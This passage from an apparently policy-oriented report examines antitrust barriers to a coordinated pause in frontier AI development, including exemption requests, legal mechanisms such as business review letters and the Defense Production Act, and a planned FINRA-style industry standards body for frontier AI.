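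The federal government has offered little help. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidelines, according to the Mercatus Center, but they do not appear to have issued any by early December. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and for antitrust exemptions at the same time.

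Many antitrust specialists also oppose an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common view was that developers need no exemption but that official guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for rules that limit competition. Another thought that agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all, partly because of the Professional Engineers case.

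Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", which explains how the department would apply antitrust law to it. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research but excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests a narrow, time-limited exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. Alaga and Schuett point to section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies that cooperate at the government's request. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. An administration that sees the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors seems unlikely to use section 708 for a pause.

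Publishing failures is legally safer than agreeing to pause. Competitors are allowed to respond to the same public news in the same way, as long as each makes its own decision. Alaga and Schuett advise a developer that announces a finding to leave out any plans to pause and not to encourage others to pause. A published test result could therefore lead several companies to slow down without an agreement, though each would have to do so with no promise that the others will too.

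### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an organisation that might one day decide when a trigger has been met. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed it in July, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The organisation would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers.

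The companies first wanted the government to supervise the new body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised the president against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have launched it.

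*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives the fullest account of the authority's planned work. The authority would support outside testing before models are released, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself, which a US government centre already does. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or the many developers of open models. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan sets out no enforcement powers.

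Some of this work would be useful for a coordinated pause. The authority could write a standard test for monitors, choose the auditors who run it, and publish the results. It could also organise the repeat tests, which need a second, independent team.

The authority would find it much harder to order its members to pause. Like the authority, the engineers' association in the 1978 case was a private body that set rules for its members in the name of safety. The authority's three founders also compete directly with each other, and the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel". Members would also fund the authority, which would give it a reason to avoid declaring a failure that could stop their work.

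FINRA has legal support that the new authority would lack. American law requires most brokers to join it. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked a ruling could leave the authority and carry on training. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, also supervises FINRA, and such supervision can protect an industry body from antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange fix its members' commissions because the SEC had the power to review them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices like these would decide whether a FINRA for AI could work.
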